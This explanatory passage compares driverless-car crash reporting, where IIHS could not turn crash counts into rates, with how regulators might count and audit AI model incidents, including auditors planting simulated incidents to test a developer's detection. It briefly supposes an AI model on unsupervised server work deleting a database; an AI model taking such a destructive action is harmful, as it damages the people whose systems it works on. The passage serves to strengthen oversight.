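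US regulators of driverless cars already have crash counts that they can't turn into rates, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. Of the crashes that people would have reported to the police, IIHS attributed 89 to Waymo, 50 to Cruise and 10 to Zoox. Only Waymo published its driverless miles, so IIHS could not work out how often the other two crashed per mile. Its researchers also had to read each crash description to judge how serious the crash was, a method that their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

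For AI models, regulators would first have to decide what to count. A conversation about a recipe and a week of unsupervised work on a company's servers are both uses of a model, but only the second could lead to a deleted database. A useful record would separate use by what the model can reach (such as the internet, files or payments), by model version, and by whether the safeguards were on. Developers already have much of this information in their logs.

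Auditors in Illinois could check both the incident count and the amount of use behind the rate, if regulators gave them that task. They could compare the reported amount of use with the logs, and plant simulated incidents in a set of transcripts to see how many the developer's search finds. If the search found 70 of 100, a developer that had reported seven real incidents would probably have had about ten. As with test attacks, that estimate would hold only if the planted incidents were about as hard to spot as the real ones.
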